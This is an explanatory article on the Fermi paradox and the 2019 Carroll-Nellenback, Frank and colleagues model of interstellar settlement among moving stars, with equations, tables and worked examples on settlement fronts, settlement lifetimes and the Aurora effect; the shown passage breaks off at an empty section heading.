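# The Aurora effect: how a settled galaxy could leave Earth unvisited

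## How the absence of visitors became an argument that we are alone

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between two observations: the Milky Way is old enough for technological species to have arisen and spread across it, and nobody has found a trace of one. The Aurora effect, part of one proposed resolution, is the possibility that a habitable world cannot be settled, which could make settleable worlds rare even if habitable ones are common. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and included the effect in a mathematical model of settlers spreading among moving stars. In the model, settlers can cross the galaxy well within its lifetime, but many systems they could live in may be empty at any given moment because settlements die out and take time to replace. The rarity of settleable worlds contributes to this result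 but does not produce it alone.

The model is a response to a 1975 argument by the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who used the absence of visitors on Earth as evidence about the entire galaxy.

### Hart's argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with what he called Fact A: there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Later writers usually take Fact A to cover artifacts as well as beings. Hart held that Fact A needs an explanation like any other fact, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

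1. If other technological species existed in the galaxy, at least some of them would travel to other stars and settle there.
2. Their settlements would found further settlements, and the species would cross the galaxy in a small part of the galaxy's age.
3. In doing so it would reach the Solar System and settle it.
4. The settlers would still be here, and we would notice them.
5. We notice no one (Fact A).
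6. Therefore no such species exists, and we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy.

In most of his paper, Hart tried to eliminate the alternatives. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship that set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel could cruise at a tenth of the speed of light and brake at its destination. This was his answer to people who held that interstellar travel is physically impossible. A flight to Sirius would take 88 years, but the travelers could spend it in suspended animation or raise children on board to finish the trip.

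Others supposed that extraterrestrials could come but preferred not to. Hart replied that a motive explains Fact A only if it holds for every species at all times. Spiritual contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of an imaginary planet, Vega III, stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but it would also have to explain why their descendants stayed at home a thousand years later, and why every other species did the same.

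The second premise rests on an estimate of travel time. Suppose that a species sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each settlement later sends out its own. If the settlements don't pause between voyages, the frontier advances at the speed of the ships, and at a tenth of light speed it crosses most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. If they pause for as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles. Hart therefore reasoned that anyone who set out more than two million years ago would have arrived by now. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, 5,000 times as long. Settlers could still be on their way only if the first star-faring species had appeared within the last two million years, and Hart thought it too great a coincidence that it had appeared so close in time to us.

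That left the possibility that visitors came and went. A visit 50 million years ago would not require a coincidence, but Hart asked why nobody in all the time since had come and stayed. He assumed that a settlement lasts or is soon replaced. He gave this assumption much less attention than rockets and motives, and the 2019 model depends on relaxing it.

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument by replacing settlers with machines. A self-replicating probe would fly to a star, mine material there, build copies of itself and send them onward, so its makers would need to build only the first few. Tipler estimated that such machines could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of his day, as Gray (2016) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues credit both Hart and Tipler with a crossing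 time of about 650,000 years, though that number appears in Hart's paper and depends on his faster ships. Either figure is a small fraction of ten billion years. Tipler also went further than Hart, concluding in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that the absence of visitors rules out other intelligent life throughout the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes our own.

Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a faulty line of copies might multiply without limit. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considered this fear exaggerated. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, one per star, whereas a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop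 cancer. The comparison is loose, but Sagan and Newman's objection also requires every civilization to be prudent, a difficulty Hart had already pointed out.

The name "Fermi paradox" is misleading. Gray points out that Enrico Fermi's lunchtime question of 1950, "where is everybody?", expressed doubt about interstellar travel, not about other civilizations, and that Hart's argument is not a formal paradox because its premises are uncertain.

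### Settlers who spread slowly

One reply accepts that settlers would travel but denies that they would have reached Earth by now. In *Galactic Civilizations*, a report published as a journal article in 1981, Newman and Sagan (1978) accused Hart of confusing the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement front, the moving boundary between the settled and unsettled parts of the galaxy. A new settlement starts with a few people and must grow before it can launch its own ships, which slows the front.

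Newman and Sagan described the growth of a settlement with a standard equation from population biology:

dN/dt = γN(1 − N/Nₛ)

Here N is the population, γ is the yearly growth rate and Nₛ is the largest population that the planet can support. The population grows exponentially while N is small, and growth stops as N approaches Nₛ. If γ is small, a new settlement takes a very long time to make its first launch, and the time that ships spend in flight hardly matters.

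Newman and Sagan concluded that any society that avoids severe overcrowding must keep its growth rate, γ, very low, whatever its biology or customs. At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, even settlers who moved outward at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within 50 parsecs (about 160 light-years) to the Earth's present density in 500 years. After that the growth rate must fall, because exponential growth outpaces the volume of any expanding sphere.

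They combined this growth with a diffusion model of emigration and found that settlers from the nearest civilization could have reached the Earth only if that civilization lasted more than 30 million years. With no population growth, the threshold rose to 13 billion years, longer than the age Hart gave for the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report a lower threshold of 3 million years from the published work, and add that its authors thought a longer settling phase implausible. On this account, no one has visited the Earth because there are too many worlds to settle in the time available.

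The result depends on what drives people to leave. The physicist Eric Jones had simulated a similar process with faster population growth, and his front moved at about 6 percent of the speed of the ships, fast enough to cross the galaxy in tens of millions of years. Newman and Sagan's calculation could reproduce his result. They disagreed with Jones about the growth rate, but both sides assumed that only well-populated planets send out ships. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) rejected that assumption in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. If emigration cannot relieve overcrowding, as the 500-year calculation implies, then overcrowding is a poor explanation for why anyone would emigrate. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, later wrote in the magazine Nautilus, in *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020), that limiting the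 population of each settlement does not limit the number of settlements, so a network of small, stable communities could expand quickly.

That seems the better of the two positions. Newman and Sagan's arithmetic shows that no planet's population can grow forever, but it doesn't establish how often a planet with a steady population might send out a ship.

### Settlements that never launch

Geoffrey Landis, who worked at NASA's Lewis Research Center, looked for an explanation that did not require all civilizations to share a motive. His model, published in 1998, uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. He assumed that ships have a limited range, so each settlement can reach only a few neighbouring stars, and that settlements are too far apart to control one another.

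Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, sets out the rules of the version that Landis simulated. Stars are points on a cubic lattice, each with six neighbours. One star holds a launching settlement, which sends ships to all its empty neighbours. Each new settlement becomes a launching settlement with probability P or a stay-at-home settlement with probability 1 − P, and it never changes type. No star is settled twice.

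The outcome depends on whether launching settlements produce enough others like themselves. On this lattice, the critical value of P is about 0.312. Below it, expansion always stops after a finite number of settlements, with stay-at-home settlements enclosing the rest. Above it, expansion can continue without end but leaves voids, because a star whose neighbours all stay at home never receives a ship. If P is one third, the chance that six neighbours all stay at home is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent. Larger voids form where stay-at-home settlements surround a group of stars. At the critical value, settled and empty regions can both be arbitrarily large.

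Landis proposed that the Earth lies either in a void or beyond the edge of an expansion that stopped. He counted five single, roughly Sun-like stars within 30 light-years and took five as a reasonable number of neighbours. For P, the probability that a colony goes on to found others, he chose one third, but said he had no way to estimate it. These two values happen to put the galaxy near the critical point, where the voids are large, so the size of the voids depends on his guess for P. At P = 0.8, the chance that six neighbours all found no colonies falls below one in ten thousand.

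Later versions kept the basic idea. Cartin reports that Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman allowed each star up to 26 neighbours and still found voids as wide as 30 light-years. Cartin replaced the lattice with the positions of known stars within 40 parsecs of the Sun. In his simulations, settlers reached the Solar System only with certain combinations of ship range and launch probability.

Wiley objected that the voids in Landis's model depend on two rules that are hard to believe. A settlement never dies, and a stay-at-home settlement never starts launching new ones. Wiley relaxed each rule in turn, keeping six neighbours and P at one third. When settlements on the enclosing shell died after a fixed lifetime, they left gaps, and the launching settlements trapped inside spread out through them. Gaps also opened when every settlement had a 1 percent chance per time step of switching between launching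 and staying at home. Given enough time, settlers reached every point in the simulation in both cases, though in the first only if settlements lived long enough to keep the whole expansion from dying out.

Landis had expected refinements of his model to leave its main features alone, but Wiley showed that two modest ones remove the permanent voids. In Wiley's result, settlers visit every star at some time, but his own picture of the version with dying settlements includes many sites that are vacant again after a visit. Fact A concerns the Earth now, so it would hold if the Sun were between settlements, just as it would if nobody had ever reached it.

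### Fixed motives and fixed stars

In 2014, Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the error Hart had complained about in the case of the contemplatives of Vega III. The fallacy is to take an explanation that might suit one culture of one species and apply it to every culture of every species for the whole history of the galaxy. One could defend such an explanation by supposing that only a few star-faring species ever arose, so it would have to hold only a few times. Wright and colleagues answered that this concedes most of what Hart argued for, since it makes intelligent life rare.

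The objection applies to Newman and Sagan's assumption that every civilization loses interest in settling new worlds after a few million years. It applies less directly to Landis, who allowed motives to differ between settlements but assumed that each settlement's motive never changes. It does not apply to extinction, because a dead settlement launches no ships, whatever its people once wanted, and a model can include such deaths without a theory of alien psychology.

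Nearly all of these models also wrongly treat the stars as stationary. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found only one earlier study, from 2015, that included the stars' motions. Leaving them out does little harm if ships are fast, because the settlers finish before the stars have moved far, but it matters a great deal for any claim that settlement stalls or that voids persist. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at roughly 30 kilometres a second, fast enough to cover ten light-years in about 100,000 years. A settlement with no empty star in range can wait until one drifts by, and the stars carry settlements into unsettled regions. Landis knew that he had ignored this drift, but suggested that a civilization that had gone millions of years without settling new worlds would probably never start, which is again an assumption about motives.

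In their 2019 paper, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and Adam Frank of the University of Rochester, Caleb Scharf of Columbia University, and Wright tried to correct both faults. They wanted to avoid assumptions about the settlers' intentions and motives, which they called "agency", so their model uses mechanical rules. Each settlement launches ships at regular intervals, and each ship goes to the unsettled system it can reach soonest. These rules are still an assumption about behaviour, but in adopting them the team accepted Hart's first premise instead of looking for reasons why nobody would travel. The stars in the model move, and in the later part of the paper settlements have finite lifetimes.

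The authors also dropped the common assumption that settlers could remake any planet to suit themselves, since that too is a guess about what settlers want and can do. They used a single number f, the settleable fraction, for the share of star systems that could be settled. In Kim Stanley Robinson's 2015 novel *Aurora*, a ship travels for some 160 years to a moon that appears fit for human life, but a prion-like organism there kills members of the landing party. Frank called the possibility of such worlds the Aurora effect, after the novel, and Nautilus quoted Wright's summary of it as "habitable, but not settle-able."

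## The case that settlers would already be everywhere

The first half of the 2019 paper supports Hart. Before considering the death of settlements, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues asked how fast settlers could spread among moving stars. They found that even slow, short-range ships would have had time to reach every settleable system in the galaxy.

Wright and colleagues had reached a similar answer in 2014 with a rough estimate. They imagined ships that travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, or 30 kilometres a second, and leave each settlement once every 10,000 years. Such a ship takes about 100,000 years to reach a neighbouring star. Stars move about as fast as these ships, so new ones keep coming within range, and settlers spread much as one gas mixes into another. The team estimated that settlers would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years. The 2019 paper replaced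 this estimate with equations and simulations.

### The rules of the model

In the model, settled systems launch probes. These are not necessarily self-replicating machines like Tipler's: a probe is any ship that flies to a nearby system and founds a settlement there. Five quantities describe the process:

- v_p, the speed of a probe relative to the system that launched it;
- d_p, the probe range, or the greatest distance a probe can travel;
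- T_p, the time a settlement needs to build a probe;
- v_s, the average speed of the stars, about 30 kilometres a second near the Sun;
- fρ, the number of settleable systems in a given volume, where ρ is the density of all star systems and f is the settleable fraction.

Each probe goes to the unsettled system it can reach soonest, and if none is in range, the settlers wait for one to drift closer. The stars move in random directions, and their speeds are distributed like those of molecules in a gas.

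Every new settlement behaves like the one that founded it, with the same probes and building time. Real settlements would surely differ, but treating them as identical keeps the mathematics manageable. In the simulations, settlers also never aim at a system that others have already targeted. Real settlers, many light-years apart, could hardly know which systems those were, so they would waste some voyages that the simulated settlers avoid.

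### How fast the front moves

The speed of the settlement front depends mainly on how many targets a settlement has within reach. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues measure this with the normalized density:

η = fρd_p³

η is the average number of settleable systems in a cube whose sides are as long as the probe range. A probe can reach anywhere in a sphere with that radius, which holds about 4.2 times as many. Near the Sun there are about 0.08 star systems per cubic parsec, or 0.0023 per cubic light-year. For a range of 10 light-years, η is 0.0023 × 1,000 × f, or 2.3f, where f is the fraction of systems that are settleable. η is proportional to the cube of the range, so doubling the range multiplies η by eight.

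When η is large, settlers always have somewhere to go, and only flying and building take time. If each probe flies its full range, the front moves at

v = d_p / (d_p/v_p + T_p)

A probe that travels at 1 percent of the speed of light covers 10 light-years in 1,000 years. If the new settlement takes 100 years to build its own probe, the settlement front advances 10 light-years every 1,100 years, or at 91 percent of the probe's speed. Most targets are closer than the probe's full range of 10 light-years, so settlers spend a larger share of their time building. Averaged over targets at random distances, the front moves at 87 percent of the probe's speed, or 42 percent if building takes 1,000 years.

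When η is small, most settlements have no target in range and must wait for one. The average wait is the encounter time, T_c. As a settlement drifts among the other stars at speed v_s, its range sweeps out a cylinder with a cross-section of πd_p². On average it meets one settleable system in the time

T_c = 1 / (πfρd_p²v_s)

For a range of 10 light-years near the Sun, settlers wait an average of about 14,000 years divided by f, the fraction of systems that are settleable. If one system in ten is settleable, the average wait is about 140,000 years.

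In these sparse conditions, the fastest stars carry the front forward. Settlers orbiting a fast star get ahead of the rest and settle other systems as they pass, leaving a cone-shaped wake of settlements. The fastest of a hundred stars moves at about twice the average speed, and the fastest of 100,000 at about 3.5 times the average. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore put the speed of the front at roughly 100 kilometres a second, even if the probes are much slower.

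Between these extremes, some settlements can launch as soon as they have built a probe and others have to wait. The effective launch time, T_l, is a weighted average of the two delays:

T_l = D·T_p + (1 − D)·T_c, where D = 1 − e^(−4πεη/3)

D is the chance that a settlement at the front has a useful target in range. The factor ε reduces the volume that counts, because a target must lie ahead of the front and still be empty. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues set ε to one quarter because that value matched their simulations reasonably well.

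If every system near the Sun is settleable and the probes are those of the earlier example, with a building time of 100 years, D is 0.91. The few settlements without a useful target wait so long that they raise T_l to about 1,300 years, and the front moves at about 35 percent of the probe's speed. It would still cross 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, in under 30 million years.

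### The barrier that moving stars remove

If the stars stood still, the settlement front could stop permanently, because settlers who had filled every system within range would have nowhere left to go. To find the density at which this no longer happens, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues scattered up to 10,000 points at random in a box and counted how many others a settler could reach from a typical point by hops no longer than the probe range.

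When η is about 0.17, the average distance to the nearest neighbour equals the probe range, and a settler could reach a handful of points. When η is about 0.88, the fourth-nearest neighbour is on average just within range, and nearly all the points formed a single connected network. So if stars are static, a front spreads freely only when η exceeds about 0.88. For a range of 10 light-years near the Sun, this means f must exceed about 0.38.

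The table gives the corresponding values for the same range and surroundings.

| Settleable fraction (f) | η | Average targets in range | Encounter time (T_c) | If the stars stood still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 14,000 years | The front spreads freely |
| 0.38 | 0.88 | 3.7 | 36,000 years | The front can just spread freely |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 140,000 years | Settlers reach a handful of systems and stop |
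| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.1 | 1.4 million years | Most settlements have no target at all |

Because stars move, a gap that would stop settlers permanently in a static galaxy only delays them. Even if only one system in a hundred could be settled, the average wait would be 1.4 million years, about 1/7,000 of the galaxy's ten-billion-year age.

### Testing the equations

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues checked the equations by simulating the front directly. They placed 10,000 settleable systems in a box, with settled systems on one side and empty ones on the other. The box was periodic, so a system that left through one face re-entered through the opposite face. The box also moved with the front, and settled systems that fell out of the back re-entered at the front as empty ones, so the team could follow the expansion for as long as they wanted.

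They varied η from 0.1 to 10 and probe speed from a thousandth to a tenth of the speed of light. The launch period varied from 10% to 100% of the time a probe needs to fly its full range. Each run lasted at least 100 effective launch times, and the team discarded the first 20 before measuring the front.

The measured speeds matched the equations across this range. At low densities the front moved as fast as the fastest stars, and as η rose it sped up toward the speed of the probes. The equations also predicted the thickness of the front well in sparse conditions, where the change from empty to settled space is gradual (about 100 light-years when η is 0.1 and the range is 10 light-years), but they failed in dense conditions, where the front is thinner than the length of a single probe flight. This error makes little difference to how long the front takes to cross a galaxy.

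The agreement on speed is good evidence that the equations describe the rules correctly, but the test is not wholly independent because the team had chosen ε to fit. They also started each run with the fastest star already at the leading edge, reasoning that it would get there eventually. If the boxes were cubes, they would be between 100 and 464 light-years across for a probe range of 10 light-years. Applying the results to the galaxy means extending them to distances hundreds of times larger.

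### Crossing the galaxy and filling it

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues based the crossing time on the slowest settlement front their model allows, which the fastest stars carry at about 100 kilometres a second. At that speed, the front covers 100,000 light-years in about 300 million years. Faster probes or more plentiful targets can shorten the crossing, but slower probes, a shorter range or a smaller f cannot lengthen it. Raising the building time from 100 to 1,000 years did not push it past 300 million years either. This is several hundred times Hart's 650,000 years, but only 3 percent of the age of the galaxy.

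A front could cross the galaxy and leave many systems empty behind it, so the team also estimated how long settlers would take to fill them. If every settlement founds another in each effective launch time, the number of settlements doubles over that period. About 36 doublings turn one settlement into 100 billion, roughly one for every star system in the galaxy. Those doublings fit within ten billion years if each takes no more than about 270 million years.

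Settlers with a range of 10 light-years would wait longer than that between launches only if fewer than one system in 20,000 were settleable. Even then, they might have enough time, because the galaxy would contain only about five million settleable systems, which they could fill in 22 doublings.

Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022), in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, used the same formula for the waiting time in a similar calculation, but with a slightly higher density of stars and a higher average speed of 48 kilometres a second. They found that settlers need 35 waves to reach 100 billion systems if each settlement has two destinations. The settlers could complete these waves in two billion years, with half the time spent flying and half waiting, using ships with a range of only 0.22 light-years. That is about a twentieth of the distance to Proxima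 Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

However, waiting longer cannot make up for every shortfall in range. With a range of 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or about 0.02 light-years, a settlement would wait 2.8 billion years for each encounter, so only three waves would fit into the galaxy's whole history.

Haqq-Misra and Fauchez acknowledge that they assume each passing star is still unsettled, and the doubling argument in the 2019 paper relies on much the same assumption. This is generous at first, when a young civilization's settlements lie close together and many of the stars that pass them already have settlers. It becomes more reasonable over hundreds of millions of years, as the stars steadily mix. The crossing time, which does not depend on doubling, is similar.

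### Simulations of a whole galaxy

The box simulations treat every region like the Sun's neighbourhood. Two other simulations include the galaxy's rotation and its crowded centre.

The earlier one comes from *Extragalactic SETI* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2015), which examined what a partly settled galaxy would look like from outside. The simulation represented a galaxy like the Milky Way with 500,000 particles, each standing for about a million stars, and started the settlement as far from the centre as the Sun is. Each new colony immediately sent out a very large number of probes in all directions at a thousandth of the speed of light. After 20 million years the settlers held about 15 percent of the particles. They then reached the dense inner regions, and five million years later they held half. These times are short partly because the colonies need no time to build their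 probes.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III*, simulated settlers with much more limited means. The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by energy use, with Type II using the output of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. According to Centauri Dreams, the simulated ships flew at about 10 kilometres a second, comparable to the Voyager probes, and had a range of about 3 parsecs, or 10 light-years, which would take some 300,000 years to cross. Settlements waited at least 100,000 years between launches and lasted for 100 million years, and the simulation covered a billion years.

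The team set the ships' range to about the average distance between stars where the settlement began, so growth there was slow. Stars lie closer together toward the centre, so the front accelerated as it moved inward. Carroll-Nellenback told Cooper and Patane (2021), in *A Fast-Moving Star Could be as Good as a Spaceship*, that when the front reached the centre, "it just explodes with settlements". At one point settlers reached a halo star, one of the old stars whose orbits carry them through the galaxy's disk instead of around with it. The star took them to a distant part of the disk, where they started a second front that later merged with the first.

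The outward-moving part of the front stalled where the stars thinned out. The 2019 estimate of the crossing time was meant only for the part of the galaxy inside the Sun's orbit, where most of the stars lie, so the stall need not contradict the claim that moving stars keep a front from stopping. For settlers coming from there, the Sun's neighbourhood would be one of the sparsest regions on the way to us, and the 2019 equations already use its density. The stalled front is a better reason to expect empty systems at the edge of the galaxy than to expect one here.

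### Whether settlers would wait for the stars

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, commented in Quanta Magazine's *Galaxy Simulations Offer a New Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that spacecraft would probably spread civilizations more effectively than the motion of the stars, though the mixing of stars could be important if long journeys are very hard. The model supports his view when ships are fast and targets are plentiful. Hart's ships, for example, fly 300 times as fast as the stars that carry the slowest front. Stellar motion matters when ships are slow or targets are rare, and critics of Hart might use these cases to argue that settlers could not have reached us yet.

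Settlers who want a star to come very close would also have to wait a long time. Cooper and Patane give the example of Gliese 710, a red dwarf that will pass the Sun at about a quarter of a light-year in 1.3 million years. *Unbound Close Stellar Encounters in the Solar Neighborhood* (2021) points out that migration, which takes a prohibitive amount of energy at most times, takes substantially less during these encounters. Settlers with a range of 10 light-years would not have to wait as long, since by the 2019 formula a new star comes within their reach roughly every 14,000 years.

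### Why the settlement times are upper limits

In their 2019 paper, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe their settlement times as "almost certainly lower limits", but their reasons imply that the real times would be shorter. They left out halo stars and galactic shear, the effect of stars nearer the centre completing their orbits sooner than those farther out. Both would scatter settlements more widely and speed up the front. Wright and colleagues had estimated in 2014 that a halo star orbiting against the disk's rotation, and staying near its plane, would meet about ten times as many stars in a given time as a disk star does. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also assumed that probes would not improve over hundreds of millions of years, although better probes would shorten the times further.

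The phrase should therefore read "upper limits". Wright confirmed this in Nautilus, writing that halo stars and the faster inner orbits would make settlement quicker than the team had calculated. However, the limits depend on the generous assumption that no settlement ever dies out.

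## The case that a settled galaxy can leave Earth empty

In the second half of their 2019 paper, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues allow settlements to die out. They shift from asking how soon settlers reach a system to asking what share of systems within the settled region have settlers at any one time. That share depends mainly on how long a settlement lasts compared with the time between its launches.

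### Births and deaths behind the front

The settled fraction, X, is the share of settleable systems that are settled at a given time. Behind the front it changes according to

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s

T_l is the effective launch time from the first half of the paper. T_s is the settlement lifetime, the average time a settlement remains able to launch probes. The first term is the rate at which new settlements form. Each settlement can launch a probe once every T_l on average, but only a fraction 1 − X of its possible targets are empty. The second term is the rate at which settlements die. If T_s is in years, a fraction 1/T_s of them die each year.

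In a steady state, births equal deaths and X stays constant. Setting dX/dt to zero and dividing by X gives (1 − X)/T_l = 1/T_s, and so

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

During its life a settlement gets T_s/T_l chances to launch, and a fraction 1 − X of them lead to an empty system. The product of the two is the number of new settlements it founds, which must average one in a steady state. If the average were higher, the number of settlements would grow and leave fewer empty systems, which would bring the average back down, and the reverse would happen if it were lower. For example, if settlements last long enough for four chances, three quarters of the settleable systems will be settled, so on average three of the four chances lead to systems that are already occupied.

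If T_s is shorter than T_l, the average settlement gets less than one chance to found another. It cannot replace itself even when every other system is empty, so X falls to zero.

In any steady state, each settlement founds one successor on average, however crowded the galaxy is. Many systems can stand empty only if each settlement also has close to one chance to found a successor. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reach this conclusion for a galaxy where settleable systems are sparse. They add that settlers could launch many ships, as long as only about one founds a lasting settlement.

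Ecologists have used the same equation since 1969, when Richard Levins applied it to insect pests in farmland. It describes a metapopulation, a set of local populations that die out and recolonize one another's sites. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* (North and Godfray, 2017) gives its equilibrium as one minus the ratio of the death rate to the migration rate, which is the settlement formula in other symbols. Caleb Scharf, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, compares the galaxy to the islands of the South Pacific in Scientific American's *Alone in a Crowded Milky Way*. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn Island until about the 1400s. It then stood empty, perhaps for three centuries, until mutineers from HMS Bounty landed in 1790.

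### Why rare worlds are not enough

If settlements never die, the last term of the equation disappears and X rises to 1, whatever the value of T_l. This takes longer when settleable systems are rare, but it still happens. If 3 percent of systems are settleable and probes have a range of 10 light-years, settlers who hold 1 percent of the settleable systems in a region need about three million years to reach 99 percent. If one system in a thousand is settleable, they need about 130 million years. Worlds that no one can settle stay empty, and Earth may be one of them, but X excludes them.

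Settlements dying out also leaves few gaps on its own when settleable systems are plentiful. If every system near the Sun is settleable, nearly every settlement has several others in range, and neighbours can replace a dead settlement almost as soon as they have built a probe. Scharf writes that in such a galaxy it hardly matters how long settlements last, provided they keep the technology to travel.

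Large gaps therefore require a launch time that is a sizeable part of the settlement lifetime. The Aurora effect can lengthen the launch time, because settlers wait longer when usable worlds are rarer, but a short probe range works just as well. The encounter time depends on f, the fraction of systems settlers can use, multiplied by the square of the range. Settlers who can use every system but travel only 1.7 light-years therefore wait as long for an encounter as settlers who can use 3 percent of systems and travel 10 light-years.

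### A galaxy two-thirds full

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give an example in which 3 percent of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years. Probes have a range of 10 light-years and travel at 1 percent of the speed of light. Their equations give the following values:

1. The encounter time, T_c, is 1/(π × 0.03 × 0.0023 × 10² × 0.0001), or about 461,000 years. The last factor is the speed of the stars in light-years per year.
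2. The normalized density, η, is 0.069, so the chance of having another settleable system in range is 1 − e^(−4πη/3), or about 25 percent. The factor ε from the front calculation drops out, because targets can now lie in any direction and the steady-state equation already allows for occupied ones.
3. Settlements with a target in range launch almost at once if building is quick. The other 75 percent wait for an encounter, so T_l is about 0.75 × 461,000, or 346,000 years.
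4. The settled fraction, X, is 1 − 346,000/1,000,000, or about 0.65.

About two thirds of the settleable systems have settlers at any moment, and every system repeatedly gains and loses them. A settlement lasts a million years on average, and the vacancy after it lasts about 530,000. In Popular Science's *Where are all the aliens?*, Wright said that the whole galaxy can be settled although "any given star at any given moment might not be."

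Some vacancies last much longer than the average. If settlers arrive at random, the chance that an empty system has gone without a settlement for a time T is

P = e^(−XT/T_l)

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues set T to one million years, their choice for the evidence horizon. We would notice no trace of a settlement on Earth from before that horizon. The formula then gives about 0.15, which they round to 0.1.

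That is the chance for a system that is already empty. Multiplying it by 1 − X, the chance of being empty in the first place, gives the share of all settleable systems that have been empty for a million years, which is 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.05. Since Hart wanted to explain Earth's emptiness itself, the lower number better measures how well the model accounts for it. A chance of one in twenty is unusual but not extraordinary. In a galaxy of 100 billion systems, all in conditions like those near the Sun, about 150 million settleable systems would have been empty for that long.

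The table applies the same equations to other lifetimes, with T_l held at 346,000 years.

| Settlement lifetime (T_s) | Chances to launch (T_s/T_l) | Settled fraction (X) | Chance that an empty system has been empty for a million years | Share of all settleable systems empty that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 400,000 years | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 500,000 years | 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
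| 1 million years | 2.9 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 million years | 5.8 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10 million years | 29 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

As lifetimes grow, hardly any systems are empty, so the share of all systems falls toward zero. The chance for an empty system, however, levels off at about 0.06. Judged by that chance alone, a galaxy of nearly immortal settlements would wrongly appear to fit Fact A almost as well as the paper's example does.

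### How closely the rates must match

Wright wrote in Nautilus that the Solar System could go unvisited for a million years amid many settled systems in "a pretty big region of parameter space." The table suggests a narrower region, at least for this range and this share of settleable worlds. Lifetimes below 346,000 years leave the galaxy with no settlers, and lifetimes above a million years, only about three times as long, make the chance of a long vacancy less than one in twenty.

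Kipping and Lewis (2024) argue in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that any partly occupied galaxy requires fine-tuning. In their model, each empty site gains a technological species at one fixed rate, and each occupied site loses one at another. If r is the ratio of the first rate to the second, the occupied fraction is r/(1 + r). They argue that r could take almost any value across many orders of magnitude. Most of those values leave the galaxy nearly empty or nearly full. The galaxy is partly occupied only if the two rates are similar, and there is no evident reason for them to be.

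In their model new species can arise anywhere, but in the 2019 model only a living settlement can found a new one, which makes the coincidence worse. For occupancy to stay between 10 and 90 percent, r can vary by a factor of 81, but T_s/T_l can vary only by a factor of nine, from 1.1 to 10. Nothing in the 2019 model ties T_s to T_l, since T_s depends on how societies fail and T_l depends mostly on how far apart the stars are.

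One could avoid the coincidence by supposing that the galaxy is still filling up. Kipping and Lewis reply that settlers would fill it within about a billion years, as the 2019 paper found, so we would have to live in a fairly brief transition. Their own argument assumes that every order of magnitude of r is equally likely, which reflects ignorance about the rates rather than evidence. It is still a good reason not to treat the 2019 paper's example as typical.

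### Testing the steady state

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the equation with 117 simulations that varied the settleable fraction and the settlement lifetime. Each contained 10,000 settleable systems moving at random in a periodic box, with the density and speeds of stars near the Sun. Probes always had a range of 10 light-years and traveled at 1 percent of the speed of light. The building time was 1 percent of the settlement lifetime or the encounter time, whichever was shorter, so building was never the main delay.

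The team started each run by scattering settlements at random through the box. The initial settled fraction was the equation's prediction or 1 percent, whichever was higher. Each run lasted 20 encounter times, and the team averaged X over the last one.

The first results disagreed with the simple equation where targets were plentiful. There the building time was 1 percent of the lifetime, so X should have been 0.99, but the simulations gave lower values. The reason was travel time. Simulated settlers did not launch toward a system until its previous settlement had died, so every system stood empty for at least the length of a flight. With a travel time of t_p, the corrected equation is

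X = (T_s − T_l)/(T_s + t_p)

This lowers X from 0.99 to about 0.5 if a settlement lasts only as long as the 1,000-year flight that founded it. In the example with million-year lifetimes, it barely changes X.

With this correction, the equation agreed fairly well with the simulations at both high and low densities. They differed mainly at intermediate densities (η between 0.1 and 1) with lifetimes below about 100,000 years, where more systems were settled in the simulations than the equation predicted. The settled fraction also began to climb at an η of about 0.2, well below the 0.88 at which the systems form a single connected network.

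In many simulation runs where settlements should have died out, a few lasted only because two systems happened to be close together and moving almost in parallel, so each could resettle the other. The team found a clear break between runs that reused only about six systems, which they counted as extinct, and runs that used 48 percent of the systems.

### Clusters that resettle themselves

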